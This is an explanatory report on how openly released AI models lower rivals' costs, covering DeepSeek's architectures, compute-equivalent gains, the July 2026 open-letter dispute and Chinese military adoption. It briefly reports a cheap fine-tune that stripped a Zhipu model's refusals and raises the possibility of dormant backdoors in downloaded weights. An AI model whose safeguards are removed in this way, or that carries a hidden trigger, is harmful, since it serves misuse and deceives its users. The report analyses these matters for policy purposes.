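# What rivals gain from openly released AI models: lower development costs, exposed weaknesses and the effect on defence

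## What does an open release reveal, and who says it helps rivals?

AI developers differ in how much of a trained model they publish. Some sell access and keep everything else private. Others describe the design in a technical paper or put the trained model online for anyone to download, and a few also publish the data and code. Universities, companies and governments build on what these developers publish, and competitors and the armed forces of hostile states can do the same. In July 2026, a plan in Washington to restrict Chinese open models led to a public argument between Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and much of the American technology industry over what openness does and whom it helps.

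### The parts of a model

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next. Its architecture is the design of that calculation: the layers, how they connect and how each one processes the text. Before training, the model produces nonsense because the billions of numbers in its layers do not yet have useful values. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. The final numbers are called the weights. Anyone with the architecture, the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

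Building a similar model from scratch, by contrast, requires the training data and the recipe: the code, the settings, the order of the training stages and the fixes for runs that go wrong. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a finished model's outputs, or answers. Every developer with customers provides these outputs.

A developer can open or withhold each part separately, which is why the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats openness as a spectrum. The usual stopping points look like this:

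| Kind of release | Architecture | Weights | Training recipe | Training data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | No | No | No | No | Yes, on the provider's terms |
| Technical paper alone | Yes | No | In part | Broad description | No |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | In part, if a paper comes with it | Broad description at most, as a rule | Yes, without limit |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without limit |

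Many developers call their open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the phrase overstates what the public gets, since nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, calls the model "open weight" instead, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits the company for doing so consistently. The model's licence requires some larger companies to sign a separate agreement before commercial use.

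### An example: DeepSeek-V4

On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models called DeepSeek-V4. Anyone may download the weights and code under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives exact figures for the design. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers, each with 385 small sub-networks called experts. One expert processes every token, and each token also goes through six of the other 384. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, about 3%, for each token. The paper is almost as exact about training. It states that V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, and it gives the size of the adjustments to the weights at each stage and the steps in which the engineers lengthened the passages of text, from about 4,000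 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

It also describes what went wrong during training. The model's error rate kept jumping, even after the engineers went back to an earlier saved state. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies: choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, and capping the extreme values. They admit that they do not fully understand why these work. A rival could not have discovered the first remedy by examining the finished model's weights, because it leaves no visible mark on them.

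The paper is vague about the training data. It names mathematics, code, web pages and long documents but doesn't list sources or proportions, and the model card adds only that some of the material was public and some was licensed from other companies. Such vagueness is typical. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for what a developer should disclose about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model met three of the criteria, down from six for DeepSeek's earliest models. The criteria cover data, computing resources and development methods rather than layer design, so a release can meet very few of them and still reveal exactly how the network is structured to a competitor.

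Across the whole audit, open-weight releases met about five of the 24 criteria on average, and fully open ones met about 16. Ul Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference follows from their definitions, because they sorted the models partly by whether code and data were available. Still, none of the 27 open-weight entries met either the criterion for training code or the one for replicable data.

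Apertus 1.5 is fully open. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, lead the project with the national supercomputing centre, and they publish the model's weights, training code, datasets and intermediate saved versions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. So the releases that teach a competitor most about how to build a model are not those of the best models. *Puro-2B* (2026) adds that a training run can be fully reproducible and still too expensive for a small research group to repeat. That expense offers little protection against a state or a large company with its own data centre.

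### What a rival gains

A rival could use a release to build a comparable model for less money or in less time. It could also find weaknesses more easily, both in the released model and in products built on it, because it can study the weights directly instead of sending questions to a hosted service. Defenders may gain as well. Researchers who can inspect a model may find its faults before an attacker does, and people who protect computer networks can run a capable model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone.

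One sum covers all of these:

marginal gain = cost without the release − cost with the release

Cost can mean dollars, months or, for an attacker, the number of attempts before an attack works. The cost without the release is difficult to estimate. It is the cost of the cheapest route the rival would otherwise have had, which is rarely starting from nothing. That route might be the rival's own research, an older open model, another laboratory's paper or a set of answers collected from a closed model.

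In an invented example, a laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training. A rival that spends $100 million a month on training then saves $50 million a month, or $1.8 billion over three years. Only part of that saving is due to the release if the rival's own researchers would have found the method in six months, for another $12 million of research. From the seventh month on, its training costs would have been the same without the release. The release therefore saved it six months at $50 million plus the $12 million of research, $312 million in all, or about a sixth of the $1.8 billion. If a third laboratory was going to publish the same method in two months anyway, the gain drops to about $100 million.

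But saving six months could eliminate the lead over a rival that is only a few months behind, and a figure in dollars doesn't show that.

This way of counting entered American policy through NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, which reported on open weights on 30 July 2024 under an order from President Biden. NTIA called it marginal risk and marginal benefit, and pointed to a framework that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had published earlier that year. To count as marginal under NTIA's test, a risk had to be larger for powerful models with open weights than for equally powerful closed ones, and larger than the risk from search engines, other existing technology and less capable AI models. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from weights that people had already downloaded. On that basis, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor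 open models and not restrict them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the test is still in use.

Measuring each release against earlier ones can miss their combined effect, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases in a row could add a lot together even if each added little. NTIA partly addressed this concern by warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also admitted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might arrive only after its release.

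### The letter and the reply

The dispute of July 2026 began with Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration was already considering ways to keep American companies from using Chinese open models. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* lists these options: putting the Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, issuing official warnings about them, and publicly pressuring the American companies that use their models.

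On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign, and published a reply on 27 July.

Both sides had money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups, many of which depend on cheap models. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, pointed out that these two firms in effect signed twice, because the list also includes a lobby group they had set up.

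Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three most prominent companies missing from the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. Yang, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to list their shares at valuations near $1 trillion. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend, which weakens the theory that sellers of closed models were bound to oppose the letter. Anthropic was now the only one of the three that had not signed, and Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim.

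Amodei was not asking for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. Both sides also accept that a developer cannot take weights back after releasing them.

The two documents mostly discuss different rivals. Microsoft and its co-signatories treat competition between companies as a benefit, arguing that open weights let more firms compete in models, chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers prices. They never mention China, and they refer to foreign competitors only when warning that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. But he calls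 it "irrelevant" to that danger whether such a government releases its models openly, since the worst case may be a model that it trains in secret for its army. He proposes denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would also reduce the number of customers Nvidia can sell to.

So neither side argued that American open releases are what lets China catch up. That claim fits better with cases like the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, in breach of Meta's licence, which Özcan and colleagues cite. Even there, use alone does not establish a marginal gain, because that depends on what the military could have used instead.

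Amodei does think rivals gain from distillation. He says it takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. This gain comes from closed models, whose outputs any customer can collect. The signatories defend distillation as a common, legitimate and long-established technique, but concede that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise real concerns. DeepSeek-V4 is an example of the legitimate kind, since its developers trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. For the unlawful kind, the signatories propose "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", and Anthropic endorsed that exact wording.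 But the two sides agree on less than this suggests, because the signatories never say where legitimate distillation ends. Huxiu read that omission as an early attempt to shape the rules.

The explicit disagreement is about defence. Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so people who protect networks need comparably strong models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that openness makes models safer because a broad community can test them, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, much as it does with open-source software. Huxiu doubts that comparison, because a programmer can read source code line by line but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model, which has some value but is a weaker argument for openness.

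Amodei denied that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. This slightly overstates his opponents' claim, as they wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. He gave the example of biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver.

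The policy implications depend on when evidence of harm is required. The signatories also favour rigorous testing, but they want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Under the signatories' rule, the first proof of harm could come from a released model that nobody can withdraw, while Amodei's would make defenders wait for models that may turn out to be harmless.

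## How much does a published architecture save a rival?

The architecture is the easiest part of a model to copy. A rival can rebuild it from a few pages of equations and a list of sizes, without the publisher's data or weights. But unlike a rival that downloads trained weights, one that copies only the design must still pay for a full training run. The design's value therefore depends on how much it lowers the cost of training and of running the finished model, and on how much research it lets the rival skip.

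### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips carry out to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function f(C), because the factor can differ between small and large runs. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, then:

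compute with the better method = C / f(C)

If the old method takes 4×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, a method with a twofold efficiency gain needs 2×10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same performance.

Suppose a rival has only a tenth of the leader's compute, 4×10²⁴ FLOP. With the better method it can do what used to take 8×10²⁴, which still leaves it a factor of five behind a leader that doesn't use the method. If the leader does use it, which is likely if the leader published it, the gap is tenfold again. To close that gap through better methods alone, the rival would need more than three separate doublings in efficiency that the leader lacks.

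These factors can also be expressed as time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. At that rate, compute doubles in about six months and grows ten-fold in about 20 months. A two-fold gain that only the rival has would therefore shorten a 20-month lag to about 14 months, which is useful but leaves the rival far from parity.

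### Latent attention

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, combines two designs that the company had already published. Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model runs, and DeepSeekMoE, a form of mixture of experts, saves compute in training.

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to draw on the earlier text. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token each head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The head multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to get a relevance score, then adds up the earlier values in proportion to their scores. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the server stores them instead of recomputing them. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each value and in the main part of each key. Storing all of these would take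 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers.

DeepSeek's engineers compress them, as they set out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

1. The layer multiplies its representation of the token, about 7,000 numbers, by a matrix that reduces it to 512. The server stores this short list, the latent vector, in place of the keys and values.
2. Two further matrices can expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads.
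3. One extra key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share, records the token's position in the text. The server stores this as well.

The server doesn't have to expand the latent vector stored for every token. If q is a query, c a latent vector and U the matrix that expands c into a key, then q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c, so the server can apply Uᵀ to the query once and compare the result with the stored latent vectors. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, notes that the matrix for the values merges with the head's output step in a similar way.

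That leaves 576 numbers per layer, a figure *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) also gives for this design. At two bytes each over 61 layers, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 328 kilobytes for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. Both models already save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 would need about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 66.

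This lets a rival serve more users or handle longer documents with the same chips, but it doesn't count towards the compute-equivalent gain, which covers only training.

### DeepSeek's mixture of experts

After attention, an ordinary "dense" transformer passes every token through one large sub-network. A mixture of experts, like the one in DeepSeek-V4, replaces that sub-network with many small ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs the token through the highest-scoring ones and adds their results, weighted by score.

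Earlier mixture-of-experts models often had only 8 or 16 experts, so each had to cover many unrelated subjects, and several ended up learning the same basics. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split the experts into smaller ones and used proportionally more of them per token, without changing the amount of computation. For example, splitting 16 experts into 64 quarter-sized ones and using eight per token instead of two raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. They also added shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn what all text has in common.

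A router that keeps choosing the same few experts leaves the rest untrained. Developers usually add a penalty to prevent this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek's engineers instead added a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered the correction for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not how much each one contributes.

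Dai and colleagues tested the basic design fairly cleanly. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights on the same two trillion tokens as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-weight model. It performed about as well with about 40% of the computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.5. In a preliminary test, a mixture with 145 billion weights matched a dense model with 67 billion using 28.5% of the computation, a gain of 3.5. The mixtures need more memory, because the machines must hold every weight, whether or not a given token uses it.

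According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 used about 250 billion FLOP for each token of training, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed all other open models, so it seems to have beaten Llama with about a tenth of the computation per token. The architecture probably accounts for only part of that difference. If the controlled tests are a guide, it explains a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, and the remaining factor of about three or four must come from elsewhere, such as better data, the training recipe or the distillation that DeepSeek used in post-training. Llama may also have been an inefficient model to compare with.

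Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek priced the whole run at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 per hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the reported chip hours against standard formulas, which gave 2.5 million, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. The design was cheap to train, but its cost still fit the usual relationship with model size and amount of training text.

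At DeepSeek's price per operation, the 4×10²⁵ FLOP run in the example above would cost about $58 million, and a two-fold efficiency gain would save $29 million. DeepSeek's $5.576 million excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. A rival that copies the design can also avoid some of that spending, but DeepSeek's paper gives no figure for it.

### Who adopted the designs

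Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the architecture as similar to V3's and sets out the differences. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University adopted latent attention in GLM-5 (*GLM-5*, 2026).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 80 |
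| Weights in total | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 744 billion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 40 billion |
| Experts the router chooses from | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 28.5 trillion |

Moonshot's K2 keeps the structure of DeepSeek's V3 and changes only a few settings. Shaowei Liu, an engineer at Moonshot, explained that before training K2 the company ran a large number of experiments on other architectures. None beat V3's, and the best only matched it. K2 already involved two big unknowns, its size and a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), and the team didn't want to add a new architecture as a third.

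Moonshot still paid for its own architecture search, but it gained evidence from DeepSeek that the design works at full size. Small experiments can't provide that evidence, so Moonshot would otherwise have needed a full training run to get it.

The largest change was the number of experts. V3 has 32 times as many experts as it uses per token, and K2 has 48 times as many. In Moonshot's tests, raising this ratio from 32 to 48 cut the compute needed to reach the same error by a factor of 1.15. Moonshot published this result as well. DeepSeek's V4-Pro later had 384 experts for its router to choose from, the same number as K2, so DeepSeek may have learned something from Moonshot in return.

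Copying latent attention took some work because it did not fit well with Muon, a newer optimizer that Moonshot and Zhipu both used. In a trial run at Moonshot, the relevance scores in the attention heads climbed past 1,000, which can ruin training. The standard fix adjusts the full keys, but latent attention never computes those when the model runs. Moonshot's engineers therefore had to devise their own fix, which shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score gets too high.

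At Zhipu, DeepSeek's latent attention scored 48.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, against 53.3 for grouped-query attention. Zhipu's engineers raised the score to 51.8 by applying the optimizer to each attention head separately. They also changed the size and number of the heads, because DeepSeek had chosen them to suit Nvidia's H800 chip.

GLM-5 also contains a later invention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention heads process only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones instead of the whole text. This roughly halves the computation attention needs for long texts. DeepSeek trained a model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to this method, while Zhipu needed only 20 billion. Even if DeepSeek's example saved Zhipu that entire difference, the saving would equal about 3% of GLM-5's training text.

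The gain in quality was probably worth more than the savings. Zhipu tried four other ways to reduce the computation that attention needs in a small model, and the best of them lost 5.7 points on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens. With DeepSeek's method, a different small model lost only 0.35. If these were Zhipu's realistic alternatives, DeepSeek's publication let it build a model that handles long documents better for the same money.

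In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists 101 mostly recent models by type of attention. DeepSeek's latent attention appears in 24 of them, and 19 of those come from eight other developers, including Tencent and the Indian company Sarvam. But 65 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, so a developer can evidently do without latent attention. The catalogue can't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use in their closed models.

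Raschka counts Large 3, from the French company Mistral, among the 24. Mistral's model card, *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, confirms only that the model is a "granular" mixture of experts with 673 billion weights, 39 billion of them in use at a time. Those proportions are almost the same as V3's.

South Korea's national programme to build independent AI produced A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights. Its developers trained it from scratch but used DeepSeek's indexer, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). So a published design can help a country that wants to avoid depending on anyone else's weights.

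Moonshot has kept borrowing too. Kimi K3, the model behind the dispute of July 2026, uses latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own design in the other 69, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3.1 Pro, which followed in November, those 24 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. K3 also has a compressed type of expert layer that Raschka considers essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. This is the closest any case here comes to an American publication helping a Chinese rival. Most of the well-documented borrowing is between Chinese companies.

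### Gains that grow with compute

A twofold gain at every scale leaves the ratio between a large laboratory and a small one unchanged, but some improvements give larger gains to laboratories with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, tried to measure how much of past progress came from such improvements.

The researchers first ran ablation experiments on small models, replacing one modern component at a time, such as the optimizer or the method of encoding word order, and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but together the components reduced it only 7.9-fold. A rival that multiplies the published gains of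 the improvements it adopts will therefore overestimate how much compute it saves.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. To reach one level of error, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM (coincidentally the same figure as before), and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times less. If their curves are extended to typical 2023 compute budgets, the transformer would need 352 times less. The other scale-dependent change was a better division of compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that gave large models too little text. DeepMind's 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

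Together these two changes account for a factor of about 1,309 out of a total of 3,360. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives these two changes 88% of it (log 1,309 / log 3,360).

When two laboratories both switch from LSTMs to transformers, the one with less compute gets a much better model but falls further behind, because transformers gain more from extra compute. In the fitted curves, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is compute. If one laboratory has ten times the compute of the other, the gap between their models after the switch is as large as a 24-fold difference in compute would have produced with LSTMs, since 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24.

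A rival may also struggle to recognise an architectural improvement whose benefit grows with scale, because the gain can look unimpressive in a small experiment. A published full-size result makes the improvement easier to recognise, as it did for Moonshot.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design may belong in this group. Its gain rose from 2.5 to 3.5 between the medium and the large model, but two tests, one of them preliminary, are too few to tell. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any mixtures of experts themselves, so they assume a constant two-fold gain based on other papers.

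The researchers' own largest model had 29 million weights, and V3 has more than 20,000 times as many, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two large changes still accounted for most of it. They ran no experiments on training data. The study covers inventions only up to 2023 and leaves out latent attention and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

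Both large changes have been public for years. Rivals already have them, so they add nothing to what a rival gains from a new release.

### How much of performance is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied finished models instead. (Neil Thompson is an author of both papers, so the two are not fully independent.) They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this equation:

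log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents progress that all developers shared, and the developer effect represents a company's own know-how. The rest is specific to each model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it into a compute factor. For the last period the effect is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. So a developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023 to get the same score.

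The figure of 7.5 is probably too high an estimate of what published architectures are worth, because it includes everything that improved models across the industry at the same time, such as better public data or stronger models whose answers others could train on.

The saving is also small compared with the growth in compute. By an outside estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

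Know-how mattered much more for less capable models than for those at the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and company know-how contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Better methods, including published ones, therefore help a rival build a decent model cheaply much more than they help it overtake the leader.

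DeepSeek's developer effect is only 2.3 relative to small developers, the lowest of the ten major developers, which is odd for a company known for efficiency. One possible reason is that the study calculates compute by multiplying a model's number of weights by its training tokens. Counting all of V3's weights, rather than only those it uses for each token, would overstate its compute 18-fold.

The compute figures for the large closed models are also uncertain, since they come from one website's estimates, but the pattern held when the researchers left those models out. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models. When they included them, frontier progress appeared somewhat less dependent on compute. The data end in March 2025, before most of the reasoning models that now lead the field. They cover only final training runs, not the experiments before them.

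### What secrecy would protect

Keeping an architecture private holds a rival back more when the rival's alternatives are worse. Moonshot failed to beat V3 but matched it several times, which suggests that a number of designs are about equally good. If so, hiding one of them achieves little. Zhipu's own alternatives for handling long texts were clearly worse, however, which suggests that hiding the better design would have held it back more. Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese company MiniMax have since built their own sparse attention, but only after DeepSeek published its version, so nobody can say how long they would have taken without it.

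Unpublished design details also leak. Engineers who change employers take with them their knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders can infer some details of a closed model's design by querying its public service.

A Chinese company can still read DeepSeek's papers if an American developer keeps its own architecture secret. Secrecy would matter most for a design that nobody else has published and that gains value with scale, as the transformer did.

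Data and training recipes are probably more worth hiding than the architecture. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others, even though they could all read the same architecture papers. They suggest that good datasets, fine-tuning, strong teacher models and engineering skill may explain the gap. Most open-weight releases reveal little about these. Companies can't fully control this know-how themselves. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those near the top of the range were 41 times more efficient than those near the bottom.

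## What do downloadable weights save beyond the design?

Moonshot copied DeepSeek's design when it built Kimi K2 but still had to pay for its own training run. Anyone who downloads K2's weights skips that run and the failed attempts and repairs behind it. The total saving depends on how much they want to change the model.

### The price of further training

A training run needs roughly the same number of operations for every token, so for a given model:

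cost of further training / cost of pretraining ≈ tokens of further training / tokens of pretraining

By this measure, adapting a model to sparse attention cost DeepSeek about 6% as much as pretraining V3, and Zhipu only 0.07% as much as training GLM-5.

DeepSeek's V3 report lists 2.664 million chip hours for pretraining, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours ($238,000), and post-training took only 5,000 ($10,000). By that count, pretraining cost more than 500 times as much as post-training.

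That ratio overstates what reuse usually saves. V3's post-training used answers from R1, another DeepSeek model, and the $10,000 excludes R1's cost. Developers have also come to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes far more computing. In this method, a model makes many attempts at each task and learns from the successful ones.

Reusing downloaded weights can still be expensive. Composer 2, the main model in the American company Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute in the final model, which means Anysphere's own training used about three times as much compute as the base had. The download saved about a quarter of the total compute, plus the time, staff and trial runs that a large pretraining run requires.

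Small changes to a released model cost far less than pretraining one. Someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a congressional report by the news site Bot Mutiny. At DeepSeek's price per operation, pretraining Zhipu's earlier GLM-5 would have cost about $10 million.

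### What the download leaves out

Without the training data and the full recipe, the new user can't correct a fault at its source or fully check what it has downloaded. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, raises the possibility of a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Sequoia doesn't allege that any Chinese model has one, but a user can't rule one out just by having the weights.

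Running the model also requires hardware. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs nine of them just to store the weights, and processing text requires additional memory.

A download provides only one version of a model. Products built on it keep working if the developer stops publishing, but they fall behind competitors that have newer models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no final policy. A company that had learned to pretrain its own models would not depend on another developer's releases.

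### ChatBIT

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a model described in a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the team had adapted a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions and process intelligence. The researchers hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

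The further training used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is 100 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the many trillions that large models learn from. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the material "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that it had achieved much. Meta had an interest in playing the case down. But with so little data to process, a military laboratory can start experimenting cheaply once somebody else has paid for pretraining.

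Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that ChatBIT appeared to succeed in demonstrations, but the evidence for this is thin. The ChatBIT researchers didn't explain how they measured performance or whether anyone had put the model into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. ChatBIT is therefore evidence of research but doesn't show that a working military system exists.

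It may not be a clear case of open release. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first Llama. Meta offered that one only to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. If the model was the first Llama, its users may have benefited from the leak. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing its rules on a model already in circulation.

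The researchers also had domestic alternatives. Alibaba released a Qwen model with 14 billion weights in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that a Chinese military language model was already on offer that year. Llama may have saved the team some months if they started early, but by the time they published, they could have used a Chinese model of about the same size.

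Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang describe a paper by two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, thought it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. Meta opened Llama to American government agencies and defence contractors in November 2024 (RSIS, 2025).

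### DeepSeek and Qwen in the Chinese military

Since 2025, most of the evidence has concerned Chinese models. In October of that year, Reuters reported finding DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Qwen in only one. Researchers and journalists have since described others:

| Date of notice | What the military buyer wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, adaptable on site | Zhipu's GLM |
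| March 2025 | A cyber range (a training site for hacking and defence) | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Tools for building software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
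| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| July 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek |

The three entries from March to August 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The rest come from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of records in the congressional report.

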